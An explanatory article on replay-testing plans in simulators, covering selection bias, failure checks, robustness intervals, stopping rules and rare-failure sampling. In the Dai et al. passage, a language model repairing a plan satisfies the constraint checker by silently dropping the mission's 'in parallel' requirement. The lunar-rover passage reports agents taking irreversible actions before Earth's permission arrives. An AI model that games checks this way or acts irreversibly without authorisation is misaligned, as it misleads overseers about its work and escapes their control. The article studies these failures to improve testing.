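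Accuracy on recorded data was again a poor predictor of how well plans worked. SALT's single-step prediction error was 1.5 to 2.2 times LeWM's across four tasks, but its plans succeeded 92.7% of the time on average, compared with 82.7% for LeWM's.

### Choosing plans by replay

Replaying a plan in a better simulator can expose errors like these, because the plan wasn't chosen to score well there. Choosing a plan by its replay score removes this advantage, because the optimizer's curse then applies to replay scores too.

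An early example is *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024), in which an underwater robot inspects tanks on the seabed. A planner with a simplified map produced five candidate plans that differed in how much risk they accepted. The researchers ran each plan several times in an underwater physics simulator with random conditions, such as currents and visibility, and compared the mean and spread of the execution times.

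The shortest plan covered 25 metres and took 293 seconds on average, with a variance of 1.92. Another plan covered 34 metres and took 294 seconds on average, with a variance of 0.02. The researchers preferred the longer plan as the safer one. Because they picked it partly for its low variance, 0.02 is probably a slight underestimate, but luck is unlikely to explain an almost hundredfold difference. That difference matters little in practice, though. If the variances are in seconds squared, even the less predictable plan has a standard deviation of only 1.4 seconds on a trip of nearly five minutes. The better reason to take the longer route is that it avoids a narrow gap between tanks where the robot might collide.

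The bias is larger when there are many similar candidates and few replays. Suppose an agent replays ten plans 16 times each, and each plan has an 80% chance of success, independent of the others. The best-scoring plan will succeed in about 94% of its replays on average. An agent that requires a 90% success rate would therefore usually accept a plan that really succeeds only 80% of the time.

### Scoring the winner again

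The simplest remedy is to choose a plan with one set of replays and score it with another. Calafiore and Campi also recommend this for fitted plans, drawing a new batch of independent scenarios once the plan is fixed and counting the failures. The method needs no prior and works for any kind of plan, including non-convex ones, but it takes extra simulator time.

*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a robot agent. The agent starts with an ordinary physics simulator and writes code for whatever is missing, such as glue that hardens or a fan that blows objects along. The exact hardening speed of the glue and position of each object are uncertain, so the agent keeps a range of plausible values for them. To score a plan, it makes 16 random draws from these ranges and replays the plan once with each. The score is the share of replays that succeed.

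All candidates face the same 16 draws, so no plan wins because it had easier conditions. But an agent that keeps revising a plan against those draws can end up with one that suits them in particular. EMPIRIC's tool for finding good settings, such as where to place a block, therefore reports two scores for the winner, one from the draws used in the search and one from 16 fresh draws. Choosing the winner doesn't bias the fresh score, but with only 16 replays its standard error can still be as large as 12.5 percentage points.

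Random draws are no longer fresh once an agent has used them to choose a plan. A plan that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing 16 fresh replays in a row. If the agent discards every plan that fails and submits another, the chance that at least one of 20 such plans passes is about 44%. The agent must therefore score the passing plan on new draws or count the failed attempts when it judges the result.

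Fresh draws also come from the same simulator, so if EMPIRIC has written no code for wind, neither set of replays will include it. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the agent's estimated probabilities matched how often its plans worked, and they note that success at the tasks does not replace such a test.

An agent can partly protect itself by comparing its earlier predictions with what happened. In one task, a robot releases balloons to lift a box to a given height, and a balloon that touches the ceiling bursts. A version of EMPIRIC without its tools for handling uncertainty relied on a simulation that left 15 millimetres of clearance, although the box had previously overshot by more than that. The full version used its past errors to reject a release with a small margin. It solved the task in all five runs, while the reduced version solved it in three and burst balloons in the other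 two. The reduced version lacked several tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fresh draws contributed.

### Repairs that change the task

Agents can also use a failed replay to repair a plan. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a repair loop for teams of machines. A language model turns a written mission into a plan and a set of formal constraints. A separate tool searches for movements that follow the plan and satisfy the constraints in a detailed model of the machines. If it finds none, it reports which constraint failed and which tasks were involved, and the language model tries again.

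In their example, two trucks have to drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. Their direct routes cross at a point both trucks would reach at the same moment. The first repair sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which takes too long at one metre per second. The second repair solved the problem and met the mission's requirements by giving each truck a 20-metre route that kept them about seven metres apart.

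But Dai and colleagues also found that after the tool reports a collision, the language model may send one truck after the other. The trucks no longer collide and the tool reports success, but the model has dropped the requirement to drive "in parallel". A 20-second deadline should prevent this, because two direct drives of 14 metres would take 28 seconds in sequence. But the tool checks only the constraints that the language model wrote, so the changed plan passes if none of them requires the trucks to move at the same time.

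New replays can't reveal this kind of failure, because the sequential plan is safe and would pass however many an engineer ran. Someone has to compare the repaired plan with the original mission, using a failure check that the repair loop can't change.

Dai and colleagues did this with scripts and by hand. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the language model, the tool reported success in 128 of 140 runs (91.4%), but five of those plans were wrong, four in a household scene and one in an earthquake rescue. Only 87.9% of runs therefore satisfied the original mission. The repair loop still helped considerably. When the researchers let GPT-5 correct formatting errors but not replan after the tool reported a failure, only 54.3% of runs satisfied the mission. When they told it that something had gone wrong but not what, 63.6% did.

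## How is a replay test set up?

To set up a replay test, an engineer freezes the plan, translates it into commands that the simulator accepts, and chooses starting states and disturbances. The engineer then runs the simulator with recorded random seeds, applies the failure checks and traces each failure to its first cause. (A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same run.) In pseudocode:

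```
commands = translate(frozen plan)
run commands once without disturbances     # tests the translation

for each seed:
    conditions = draw start state and disturbances using seed
    record     = simulate(commands, conditions)
    failures   = checks that the record does not pass
    save seed, conditions, record, failures

for each run with failures:
    cause = earliest event whose removal makes the same run pass
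```

Kristian Hammond's program CHEF (1986) is an early precedent. It wrote new recipes by adapting old ones, then simulated them. When a recipe stir-fried beef and broccoli together, the simulated broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced this to the liquid that the beef released into the pan, and changed the recipe to cook the two separately.

### A delivery to an island

Suppose a planner has to get a crate of chilled vaccine from a depot to an island clinic by 11:00. In its plan, a van leaves at 8:10, drives 45 minutes to the harbour, takes the hour-long 9:00 ferry crossing, drives another 20 minutes and delivers the crate at 10:20. The planning model contains average driving times and the ferry timetable. The execution simulator adds varying traffic and the temperature of the crate, which has to stay at or below 8 °C.

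Freezing the plan means saving its exact actions, places and times, along with any software that will correct small errors when the plan is carried out. The engineer should also set the failure checks at this point, to avoid loosening a check after a plan has failed it. If a language model wrote the plan, the engineer should save its commands rather than ask the model to generate them again for each replay. *TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) distinguishes planning errors, where the model's reasoning picks a bad action, from sampling errors, where the reasoning is right but randomness in generating the text produces a different action. A sampling error during a replay would change the plan being tested.

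Next, a program translates the plan into simulator commands. "Board the ferry" might become three commands: drive to the ramp, wait, and drive onto the deck. Suppose the program sends the van to the harbour's postal address, which is 300 metres from the ramp. The van then can't board, and the plan fails in every replay. This failure is a false alarm, because a real driver would have followed the signs to the ramp.

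A single replay without disturbances can catch this kind of error. The plan works in the planning model when the drive takes 45 minutes. If it fails in the simulator under the same conditions, either the translation is wrong or the simulator contains a permanent obstacle that the planning model lacks, such as a locked gate. The engineer has to read the record to find out which. Replaying a plan that has already worked in the real world also helps, because if that plan fails too, the fault is probably in the test.

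Translation errors can also hide failures. If the simulator's "board" command waits for the next ferry, a late van will board without an error, and the record may not show that it missed the 9:00 ferry.

For the disturbances, suppose the company has records of traffic and temperature on 200 weekday mornings. Each replay uses the traffic and temperature from one morning chosen at random, so conditions that occurred together stay together. On 30 of the mornings, the drive took more than 50 minutes, so the van would miss the ferry. Another ten were so hot that the crate would get too warm during the crossing, because the van's cooling runs off the engine, which drivers have to switch off on board. The plan therefore fails on 40 of the 200 mornings, or 20%.

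When the van is late, the first command the simulator rejects is boarding, but the problem began earlier, on the road. If the simulator skips the rejected command and continues, it will produce more errors as the van tries to reach an island address from the mainland. An engineer who counted errors would therefore overestimate the number of faults, since there is only one.

To find the cause, the engineer can rerun the same morning with one event changed. If the van catches the ferry when the drive takes 45 minutes, traffic was the cause and an earlier departure would help. On a hot morning, the simulator accepts every action and only the temperature check fails. The rerun passes only when the cooling stays on. This method needs care when a failure has two causes. If a morning was both slow and hot, the delivery would still fail after correcting either problem alone.

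In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used replays to trace the failures of a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed Moon base. In 2,033 trials under one set of rules, the rover took an irreversible step whose requirements were not met, and the researchers replayed all of these trials. In 1,405 of them the rover had never checked the requirement, in 616 it had an inconclusive measurement, and in 12 it relied on a wrong inventory record. The researchers had deliberately added planner errors to some trials, but those errors caused none of the 2,033 failures.

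### Where the disturbances come from

The delivery plan's failure rate depends on which mornings the engineer uses. Suppose 40 of the 200 mornings were Fridays, and holiday traffic would have made the van miss the ferry on 16 of them, or 40%. On the other 160 mornings, it would have missed the ferry 14 times, or about 9%. If the van is due to leave on a Friday, the 15% average over all 200 mornings is much too low.

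Averaging over different actions causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues first ran their rover in a detailed physics simulation, where 84.7% of its actions fully succeeded. They used this figure for every action in a much faster simulator, which could run hundreds of thousands of trials. But in the physics simulation, the rover succeeded at only 51.7% of button presses, while it never failed to ready its arm. Using one average for all actions makes a plan with many button presses look too reliable. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating 1,000 trials with the success rate halved to about 42%, which is lower than the rate for any single action. The rover still reached the goal in 991 of them.

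Some tests spread their conditions evenly across a range instead of drawing realistic ones. AIProbe, a tool described in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025), uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and samples from every interval. In one of its test games, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The grid can be 3 to 50 squares wide, and lava can cover any share of it, from none to all. Sampling evenly can expose failures that realistic draws would rarely reach. But the share of tests that fail is not an estimate of how often the agent will fail in use, because it depends on the ranges the testers chose.

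### Impossible tasks

When a plan fails in a replay, a better plan might have succeeded, or the task might have been impossible. If a storm cancels every ferry, no plan can get the vaccine to the island by 11:00, so it would be wrong to count the failure against the planner.

AIProbe separates the two cases with an independent planner, which tries sequences of actions in the simulator without using the agent's model. If the planner solves a task that the agent failed, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe records an environment error, meaning the task was impossible. AIProbe tests whole agents, but an engineer can use the same method on a single failed plan.

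In the lava game, about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks were impossible, and an agent with a correct model solved all the others. A test without the second planner would have counted the impossible tasks as failures, giving this agent a failure rate of 68%. When Mehta and colleagues removed lava from the agent's model, it failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 possible tasks. In a game where three agents have to reach three landmarks without colliding, only about 48 of 10,000 tasks were impossible, and the standard agents failed about 98 of the rest.

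A search that finds nothing does not always prove that a task is impossible. After its main search fails, AIProbe tries a breadth-first search, which works through all sequences of one action, then two, and so on. This can show whether a task is possible on a small grid, but when positions and speeds are continuous, there are far too many states to try. In the game Flappy Bird, the reported numbers of possible and impossible tasks add up to only about 2,300 of 10,000, perhaps because the search reached its 90-minute time limit on the others.

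In a simulator with random disturbances, the second planner could also have an unfair advantage. If it searches after the simulator has fixed the morning's traffic, it can plan to leave at 7:50 on exactly the mornings with a traffic jam, which no planner could know to do in advance. AIProbe mostly avoids this problem because it defines its tasks without randomness, but a test of the delivery plan should compare it only with plans that someone could have chosen before seeing the traffic.

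### What the failure checks can detect

The delivery plan needs at least three checks: the simulator accepted every command, the crate reached the clinic by 11:00, and the crate stayed at or below 8 °C. Without the temperature check, the plan would pass on the ten hot mornings, and its measured failure rate would be 15% instead of 20%.

Checks can use the true state of the simulated world or only what the agent knows about it. Huang and colleagues judge success from the true state. A repair counts if the equipment works again and the rover has damaged no connector. A delivery counts if the cargo is in the right place and anything that was there before is on another stand. In one run, the rover had finished its task but could not get the evidence to confirm it, so it never reported success. A check based on the rover's report would have missed this success, and it could also pass a failed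 run if the rover mistakenly reported success.

But a check of the true state can overlook a reckless decision that turned out well. In one mission, the rover needs permission from Earth to remove a module from a powered unit, because this permanently damages the connector. The researchers ran 28,000 trials in which Earth would refuse about half the time. In 27,999 of them, a rover that acted on unchecked assumptions removed the module before the reply arrived. The study counts only the 14,169 removals that Earth would have refused as hazardous, because its definition requires the assumption to be false. In the other 13,830 trials, the rover took the same risk, but Earth would have given permission. Operators would want to know about both kinds of trial, so the record should include what information the agent had when it acted.

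### Comparing two plans on the same draws

Suppose the planner also suggests collecting another parcel first, which delays the van's departure to 8:13. The van then misses the ferry if the drive takes more than 47 minutes, which happened on 40 mornings, compared with 30 missed ferries under the original plan. Adding the ten hot mornings, this plan fails 25% of the time, compared with 20% for the original.

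If the engineer replays each plan on its own 20 random mornings, the worse plan will have fewer failures about 28% of the time. This can't happen if both plans face the same 20 mornings, because the later plan fails on every morning that the original plan fails. Using the same mornings makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the estimate of either plan's failure rate more accurate, since 20 unusually quiet mornings would make both plans look better than they are.

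Even with the same seed, the two vans may meet different traffic. Many simulators draw random numbers in the order they need them, so if the later plan uses one for its extra stop, all the following numbers shift by one place. The engineer can avoid this by drawing the morning's conditions before either run starts, as the pseudocode does.

### Does an agent that can replan need the test?

So far the van has followed its plan open-loop, but a real driver who missed the 9:00 ferry would take the next one. If that leaves at 9:30, the van arrives at 10:50, still in time. The value of testing a plan is therefore less obvious when the agent can replan whenever something goes wrong.

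The success of FF-Replan supports this argument. The program won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004 while ignoring probabilities (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*). It kept only the most likely outcome of each action and made a plan with FF, a planner for worlds without chance. It followed the plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from the new state. The competition was itself a closed-loop replay, in which a server simulated the world and sent each planner the new state after every action, for up to 30 trials per problem.

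But *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) attributes the win mainly to the choice of problems. Too many of them were ordinary planning problems with some noise added, such as stacking blocks with a hand that sometimes drops one. Dropping a block does little harm, because the hand can pick it up again.

Two of the competition's driving problems show how much this matters. In both, the car may get a flat tyre, and only one of two routes has spare tyres. In one problem the driver can call for a spare, and FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. In the other, a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials there, while the best planner reached it in all 30.

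An even simpler example is a problem by Thiébaux and Little about a person stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. They can call for someone to put the ladder back, or climb down without it at a 40% risk of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome will choose to climb because that takes fewer steps, and replanning can't help after a fatal fall. Language-model agents face the same problem in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Jeong and colleagues point out that an agent can't pull a box away from a wall after pushing it there.

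A replanning agent can still do well on such problems if the test cases are easy. A later version of FF-Replan succeeded in 82% of trials on a set of tyre problems from the 2006 competition. Yoon and colleagues found that many of these problems needed no careful choice of route, and that in others the program seemed to have been lucky. They suggest using a replanner to help design harder test problems that it does not do well on.

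A closed-loop replay of the vaccine delivery would lower the failure rate from 20% to 5%, as long as the later ferry always gets the van there in time. The failures from missed ferries would disappear, but those on hot mornings would remain because no new plan can restore spoiled vaccine. Running both kinds of replay on the same mornings shows which failures the agent can recover from on the way and which it has to prevent.

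Huang and colleagues built this distinction into their rover. It may try a reversible action on an unchecked assumption, because a mistake only wastes time, but it must confirm every requirement before an irreversible action. They compared this rule with one based on FF-Replan, which allows any action unless a requirement is known to be false. When the sensors gave correct readings, the FF-Replan rule led to a hazardous irreversible action in about 7% of trials, while their own rule led to none in 21,000 trials.

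In the detailed physics simulation, the FF-Replan rule led to eight hazardous actions in 36 runs, compared with none in 58 under the researchers' rule. Six of the eight occurred in runs where the researchers had inserted a premature action, so the figures don't measure how often the planner would make such mistakes on its own. In six cases, the rover released cargo onto an occupied stand and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover had no way to pick it up, so replanning could not help. Checking the stand first usually took 5.7 seconds.

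Replay tests are still needed under this rule, because someone has to know which actions are irreversible. Huang and colleagues listed only two, removing a module from a powered unit and handing over cargo, and treated ordinary picking up and putting down as reversible. Yet in five of the 58 physics runs under their rule, the planner gave up after an item came to rest where the rover could not retrieve it. In the faster simulator, all 1,000 trials without added errors reached their goals. The physics simulation therefore revealed irreversible failures in actions that the planning model classed as safe to try.

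Closed-loop replays also have drawbacks. A recorded seed reproduces the disturbances, but a language model may answer differently, so the same failure may not happen again. The simulator must also account for the time the agent takes to respond. Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock during calls to the language model, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under their safety rule. The median mission time on their nine harder missions was 991 seconds, excluding these calls. The safety rule works at any speed, but a slower rover could miss its last chance to ask for permission before Earth sets.

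### Checking plans just before they run

An agent can also run its own short replay before it acts. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online society in which language models control tens of thousands of characters who study, work, eat, sleep and trade. Before a character acts, a program steps through the character's proposed actions, updates the character's energy, money and possessions after each one, and applies the society's rules. If any actions break a rule, the program returns the first of them.

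The software then tries simple repairs, such as adding a meal, buying a missing material or reducing the size of a trade. If these don't work, it looks for an alternative based on the character's recent successes and failures. If that also fails, it makes a new plan. The first rule violation shows where a plan stops but doesn't always show the cause. For example, a character who is too tired to work at step six may have wasted its energy at step two, and adding a nap would let the plan run without correcting that mistake.

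Fan and colleagues audited 10,149 of these checks across four tasks. The program changed at least 90% of plans in every task, and all of them in the task where characters had to make computer chips as efficiently as possible. The approved list of actions was typically more than five times as long as the proposed one and kept only about 40% of the proposed actions. A pass at this stage is therefore evidence about the repaired plan rather than the one the language model wrote.

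Even approved plans often went wrong. In the chip task, characters completed only 37% of the approved actions before the software had to correct the plan or the next round of planning began. The best result was 74%, in a task where characters had to explore a variety of actions. One reason is that the check assumes prices and stocks stay as they were when it started, while other characters keep trading. Replaying plans with random trades by other characters could show which plans depend on stable prices.

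The audit also does not show how much the check helps, because Fan and colleagues compared their full system with versions that lacked parts of the planner, but not with one that lacked the check.

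## How many replays are enough, and what does a clean record show?

Plan robustness is the probability that a plan succeeds under a stated distribution of conditions. For the vaccine plan, it is 80% over the 200 recorded mornings. According to Percassi and colleagues, Fox, Howey and Long studied in 2006 how sensitive finished plans are to uncertainty in the timing of actions.

Fritz and McIlraith (2009), in *Computing Robust Plans in Continuous Domains*, defined robustness as a probability of success and found that some plans need no replays. If an agent has 11 coins and an item's price is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a formula gives a 76% chance that the agent can buy it. Detailed simulators are rarely that simple, so engineers count how many replays succeed.

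### From a count to an interval

Percassi and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn the count into an interval. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every robustness from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the true robustness is r, the chance of a particular series of N independent replays with S successes is

r^S × (1 − r)^(N − S).

Multiplying the prior by this and rescaling gives a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of this distribution at each end. If every replay succeeds, the interval instead leaves out 5% at the lower end and extends to 1.

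If the vaccine plan succeeded in 16 of 20 replays, the interval would run from 58% to 92%. With 800 successes in 1,000, it would run from about 77% to 82%. The calculation is the same however many things in the simulator are random, because each replay draws values for all of them and produces one success or failure.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, works badly for small samples. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it estimates a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 trials. They recommend the same Beta distribution as Percassi and colleagues.

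The Beta interval contains the true robustness 95% of the time on average across possible values, but somewhat less often for some values. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, therefore prefer the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. 9,701 runs are always enough for this interval to estimate a probability to within one percentage point. The Okamoto bound, a simpler formula that many tools use, requires 18,445 runs.

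### Clean records

After N successes in N replays, the probability that robustness is below r is r^(N + 1). For 299 clean replays and r = 0.99, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the plan's robustness is above 99%. (With the uniform prior, 298 would be enough. The figure of 299 comes from the classical calculation, which asks how many replays a plan with a robustness of 99% would pass less than 5% of the time.)

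The rule of three is a quick approximation that puts the highest plausible failure rate after N clean replays at 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. By this rule, an engineer needs about 30,000 clean replays to show that a plan fails less than once in 10,000 runs. At 20 seconds each, 299 replays take about 100 minutes and 30,000 take about a week, so engineers often search for rare failures directly instead of waiting for them to occur.

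One failure raises the number of replays needed for 95% confidence in a robustness above 99% from 299 to 472, and a second raises it to 627. Good plans will often need these extra replays. A plan that fails once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed failure rate, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299.

A clean record is also less reassuring for a plan that will run many times. With the uniform prior, the chance that a plan succeeds in all of its next m runs after N clean replays is (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). After 299 clean replays, the chance of failure on the next run is 1 in 301, but the chance of at least one failure in the next 300 runs is 1 in 2.

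All of these figures depend on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk of a serious reaction. The old agent's risk was only 0.15%, and a prior based on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%.

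The uniform prior gives even odds that a plan's robustness is below 50%. That may be reasonable for an untested planner, but it is too pessimistic for one whose plans have worked for years. An engineer who uses a more favourable prior needs evidence that the new plan resembles the old ones.

### Two plans for one car

Percassi and colleagues applied their method to the car that has to come almost to rest between the 99 and 101 marks. They compared a fast plan, which takes 17 time units, with a slow one, which takes 25 and changes the acceleration less often. Both are valid in the planning model. The researchers then varied the air drag and the strength of the car's acceleration at random, within 1%, 5% or 10% of their planned values, and simulated 1,000 cases for each range.

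| Largest parameter error | Robustness of slow plan | Robustness of fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The slow plan does better because it keeps the car below the speed at which drag begins in this model, so errors in the drag hardly matter. The distance the car covers should then be proportional to its acceleration. A 1% error in the acceleration moves the stopping point by about one mark, which is just within the goal. With errors of up to 5%, only about a fifth of the possible accelerations stop the car in the right place, and with errors of up to 10%, about a tenth. This matches the results in the table.

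With 1,000 runs, the sampling error is at most about three percentage points, but raising the assumed error from 1% to 5% lowers the slow plan's robustness by about 80 points. So an engineer who doesn't know how precisely the car accelerates should measure that before running more replays.

### When should a near miss count?

With errors of up to 5%, the slow plan should still stop the car between about 95 and 105. If missing the goal by up to 3.5 marks were acceptable, the plan would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 20%. Percassi and colleagues define Bmin as the smallest tolerance at which a plan reaches a chosen success rate. To find it, they define a distance between the final state and the goal, then repeatedly halve the range of possible tolerances.

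They used this measure to study traffic-light plans for a main road in Yorkshire. A plan succeeds if enough vehicles pass through every stretch of the road, but not so many leave at the end that they congest the next area. The researchers drew 90 scenarios from traffic data for 8 a.m. on weekdays between 26 January and 15 February 2022. The scenarios differed in how many vehicles were on each stretch at the start and how many turned at each junction. The researchers tested ten plans made for different days. Robustness varied a lot between the plans, but usually differed little between the two search heuristics the planner used.

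To succeed in 90% of scenarios, most plans needed a tolerance of around 5% on a normalised scale. When the researchers required the lower end of the interval to reach 90%, the tolerance rose to about 20%. The difference is large because there were few scenarios. A plan needs 81 successes in 90 for a 90% success rate, but 87 to bring the lower end of the interval up to 90%, so the tolerance must cover all but the three worst scenarios instead of all but the nine worst.

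Even the wider tolerance may be too small. The study period contains only 15 weekdays, so several scenarios must have come from the same morning, and they probably resemble each other. If 90 independent replays all succeeded, robustness would be above 96.8% with 95% confidence. If the scenarios from each morning were practically identical, the 90 replays would count as only 15, and that lower limit would fall to about 83%.

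In a second study, a two-armed robot had to bend a jointed object into a given shape from 1,000 slightly different starting positions. With so many runs, the two ways of calculating the tolerance gave similar results. Percassi and colleagues describe these plans as generally robust, but they reached the exact goal in well under half of the runs. Some missed by wide margins and needed a tolerance of several radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), added up over the angles in the goal, to succeed 90% of the time.

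A near miss should count as a success if the result is almost as useful as reaching the goal. An underwater robot that passes a few metres from a waypoint can still survey the area, but a van that misses the ferry by one minute can't deliver its vaccine on time. The direction of the miss can matter too. In the traffic study, ten vehicles too few on one stretch count the same as ten too many at the exit, although only the second adds to congestion in the next area. Separate tolerances for each part of the goal would avoid this problem.

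The tolerance is part of the failure check, so the engineer should set it before the replays. If the right tolerance is unclear, the engineer can report the success rate at every tolerance. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for a related problem, bounds the error in all of these rates at once. After 1,000 replays, it gives 95% confidence that they are all within 4.3 percentage points of the true rates. People with different needs can then choose their own tolerance from the same results.

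### When can the engineer stop?

Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that a plan's robustness is above 99%. The engineer runs 298 replays and will accept the plan if all succeed. If one fails, the engineer may be tempted to continue to 472 replays, where one failure is acceptable, and if a second fails, to continue to 627, where two are acceptable.

If the plan's robustness is exactly 99%, accepting it is a mistake. Such a plan passes the first test 5.0% of the time, but the second chance raises the acceptance rate to 7.6% and the third to 9.4%. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, with common types of interval, someone who keeps adding runs and recalculating is certain to eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. They compare this to repeating an experiment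 until the result looks right.

In a Bayesian analysis, the Beta distribution depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, not on why the engineer stopped. If the robustness of plans were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the intervals would still contain the true robustness 95% of the time on average. But a planner might produce mostly plans just below the required 99%, and then the extra chances to pass would let through many plans that should fail.

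The simplest solution is to fix the number of replays in advance. The engineer can also plan a few looks at the results and divide the 5% error allowance between them. With two looks at 2.5% each, the first would require 367 clean replays instead of 298. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to be valid simultaneously after every run. This lets the engineer stop at any time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses them to stop tests of game-playing agents once the estimate is precise enough.

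An engineer who only needs to decide whether to accept the plan can use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two values of robustness explain the results so far. Suppose the engineer wants to reject plans with a robustness of 99% or less and accept those with 99.9% or more, with about a 5% chance of error either way. The test accepts a plan after 326 clean replays, and each failure adds about 255 to that number. Two failures in the first 185 replays lead to rejection. Either decision is acceptable for plans between the two values.

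Budde and colleagues surveyed tools that estimate probabilities from random simulations. Of the ten that can set the number of runs automatically, only two defaulted to a method that guarantees the stated confidence.

Comparing two agents can take even more runs than testing one plan. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that it takes about 356 independent trials of each robot policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Robot researchers often run only 10 to 60. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials after an unclear result invalidates an ordinary statistical test. Their method lets researchers stop early if the difference is clear, as long as they set the maximum number of trials and the acceptable error rate beforehand. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier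 methods of this kind.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that stopping early reduced the number of simulations needed to compare robot policies by 25 to 35%, and that giving partial credit for unfinished tasks could reduce it further. But partial credit measures progress, so it can't replace the success rate when an unfinished task, such as a partial delivery, has no value.

### Errors that more replays can't reduce

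The interval covers only the error from running a limited number of replays. It assumes that the replays are independent and that the simulator and the distribution of conditions are right.

Test runs are easy to keep independent when the simulator restarts with a new seed each time, but harder when the software keeps running between tests. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor doubts that the runs are independent, a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some failures. One possible reason is that a long run of successes could mean the software has stayed in one easy situation, while isolated failures suggest that the tests covered different situations.

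*Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning* (Brooks, Reed and colleagues, 2015) shows the effect of a wrong distribution. Small wheeled robots had to cross a shared space in a set order before a deadline. The researchers measured how long each movement took over 100 laps of a square, then ran 1,000 simulations for each deadline and compared them with 50 real runs. The real robots succeeded more often than the simulation predicted.

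Brooks and colleagues suspect that the estimate was pessimistic because the simulation drew each movement's duration separately. A robot that was fast on its first leg was likely to be fast on the next. But a robot that stopped slightly short of its target arrived early and might then need longer on the next leg to correct its position. Running a million simulations would only have narrowed the interval around the same estimate. To correct the estimate, the researchers would have had to record the durations of successive legs together and draw them together in the simulation.

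## How are rare failures found when detailed simulation is slow?

If a plan fails once in 10,000 runs and each detailed replay takes 30 seconds, the first failure appears after about 83 hours on average. Estimating the failure rate with a random error of about 10% takes far longer, because it requires around 100 failures (1 ÷ √100 = 0.1). Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ this precisely therefore takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs, a rule that *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also gives. For one failure in 10,000, that is a million runs, or 347 days on one computer.

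Engineers can avoid most of the slow, detailed runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, or by doing part of the work in a faster simulator. The right method depends on what they want to know. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Engineers need examples of failures to repair a plan, and the probability of failure to decide whether to run it.

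### Simulating rare conditions more often

Importance sampling draws the test conditions from a distribution in which dangerous ones are common, then corrects for the exaggeration. If a condition x has probability p(x) in the world and q(x) in the test, a run under that condition gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x).

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

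Suppose a warehouse robot's plan fails only if its gripper slips and a door jams in the same run. Each happens independently in 1% of runs, so the plan fails once in 10,000 runs. The engineer raises both probabilities to 50% in the simulator. A quarter of the runs then fail, and each failure is given a weight of (0.01 ÷ 0.5)² = 0.0004. With 250 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0004 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Estimating the rate with 10% error takes about 300 of these runs, or two and a half hours, instead of a million ordinary runs.

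This works so well because the engineer knew which conditions were dangerous. Suppose fog also makes the plan fail and occurs in one run in 10,000, and the engineer left its probability unchanged. The true failure probability is then about 2 in 10,000. But a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no fog, in which case the estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000. In about one test in 40, fog occurs in a run with no slip and no jam. That run has a weight of (0.99 ÷ 0.5)², or 3.9, and by itself raises the estimate to about 40 in 10,000. The average over many tests would be right, but nearly every individual test gives an estimate that is much too low or much too high.

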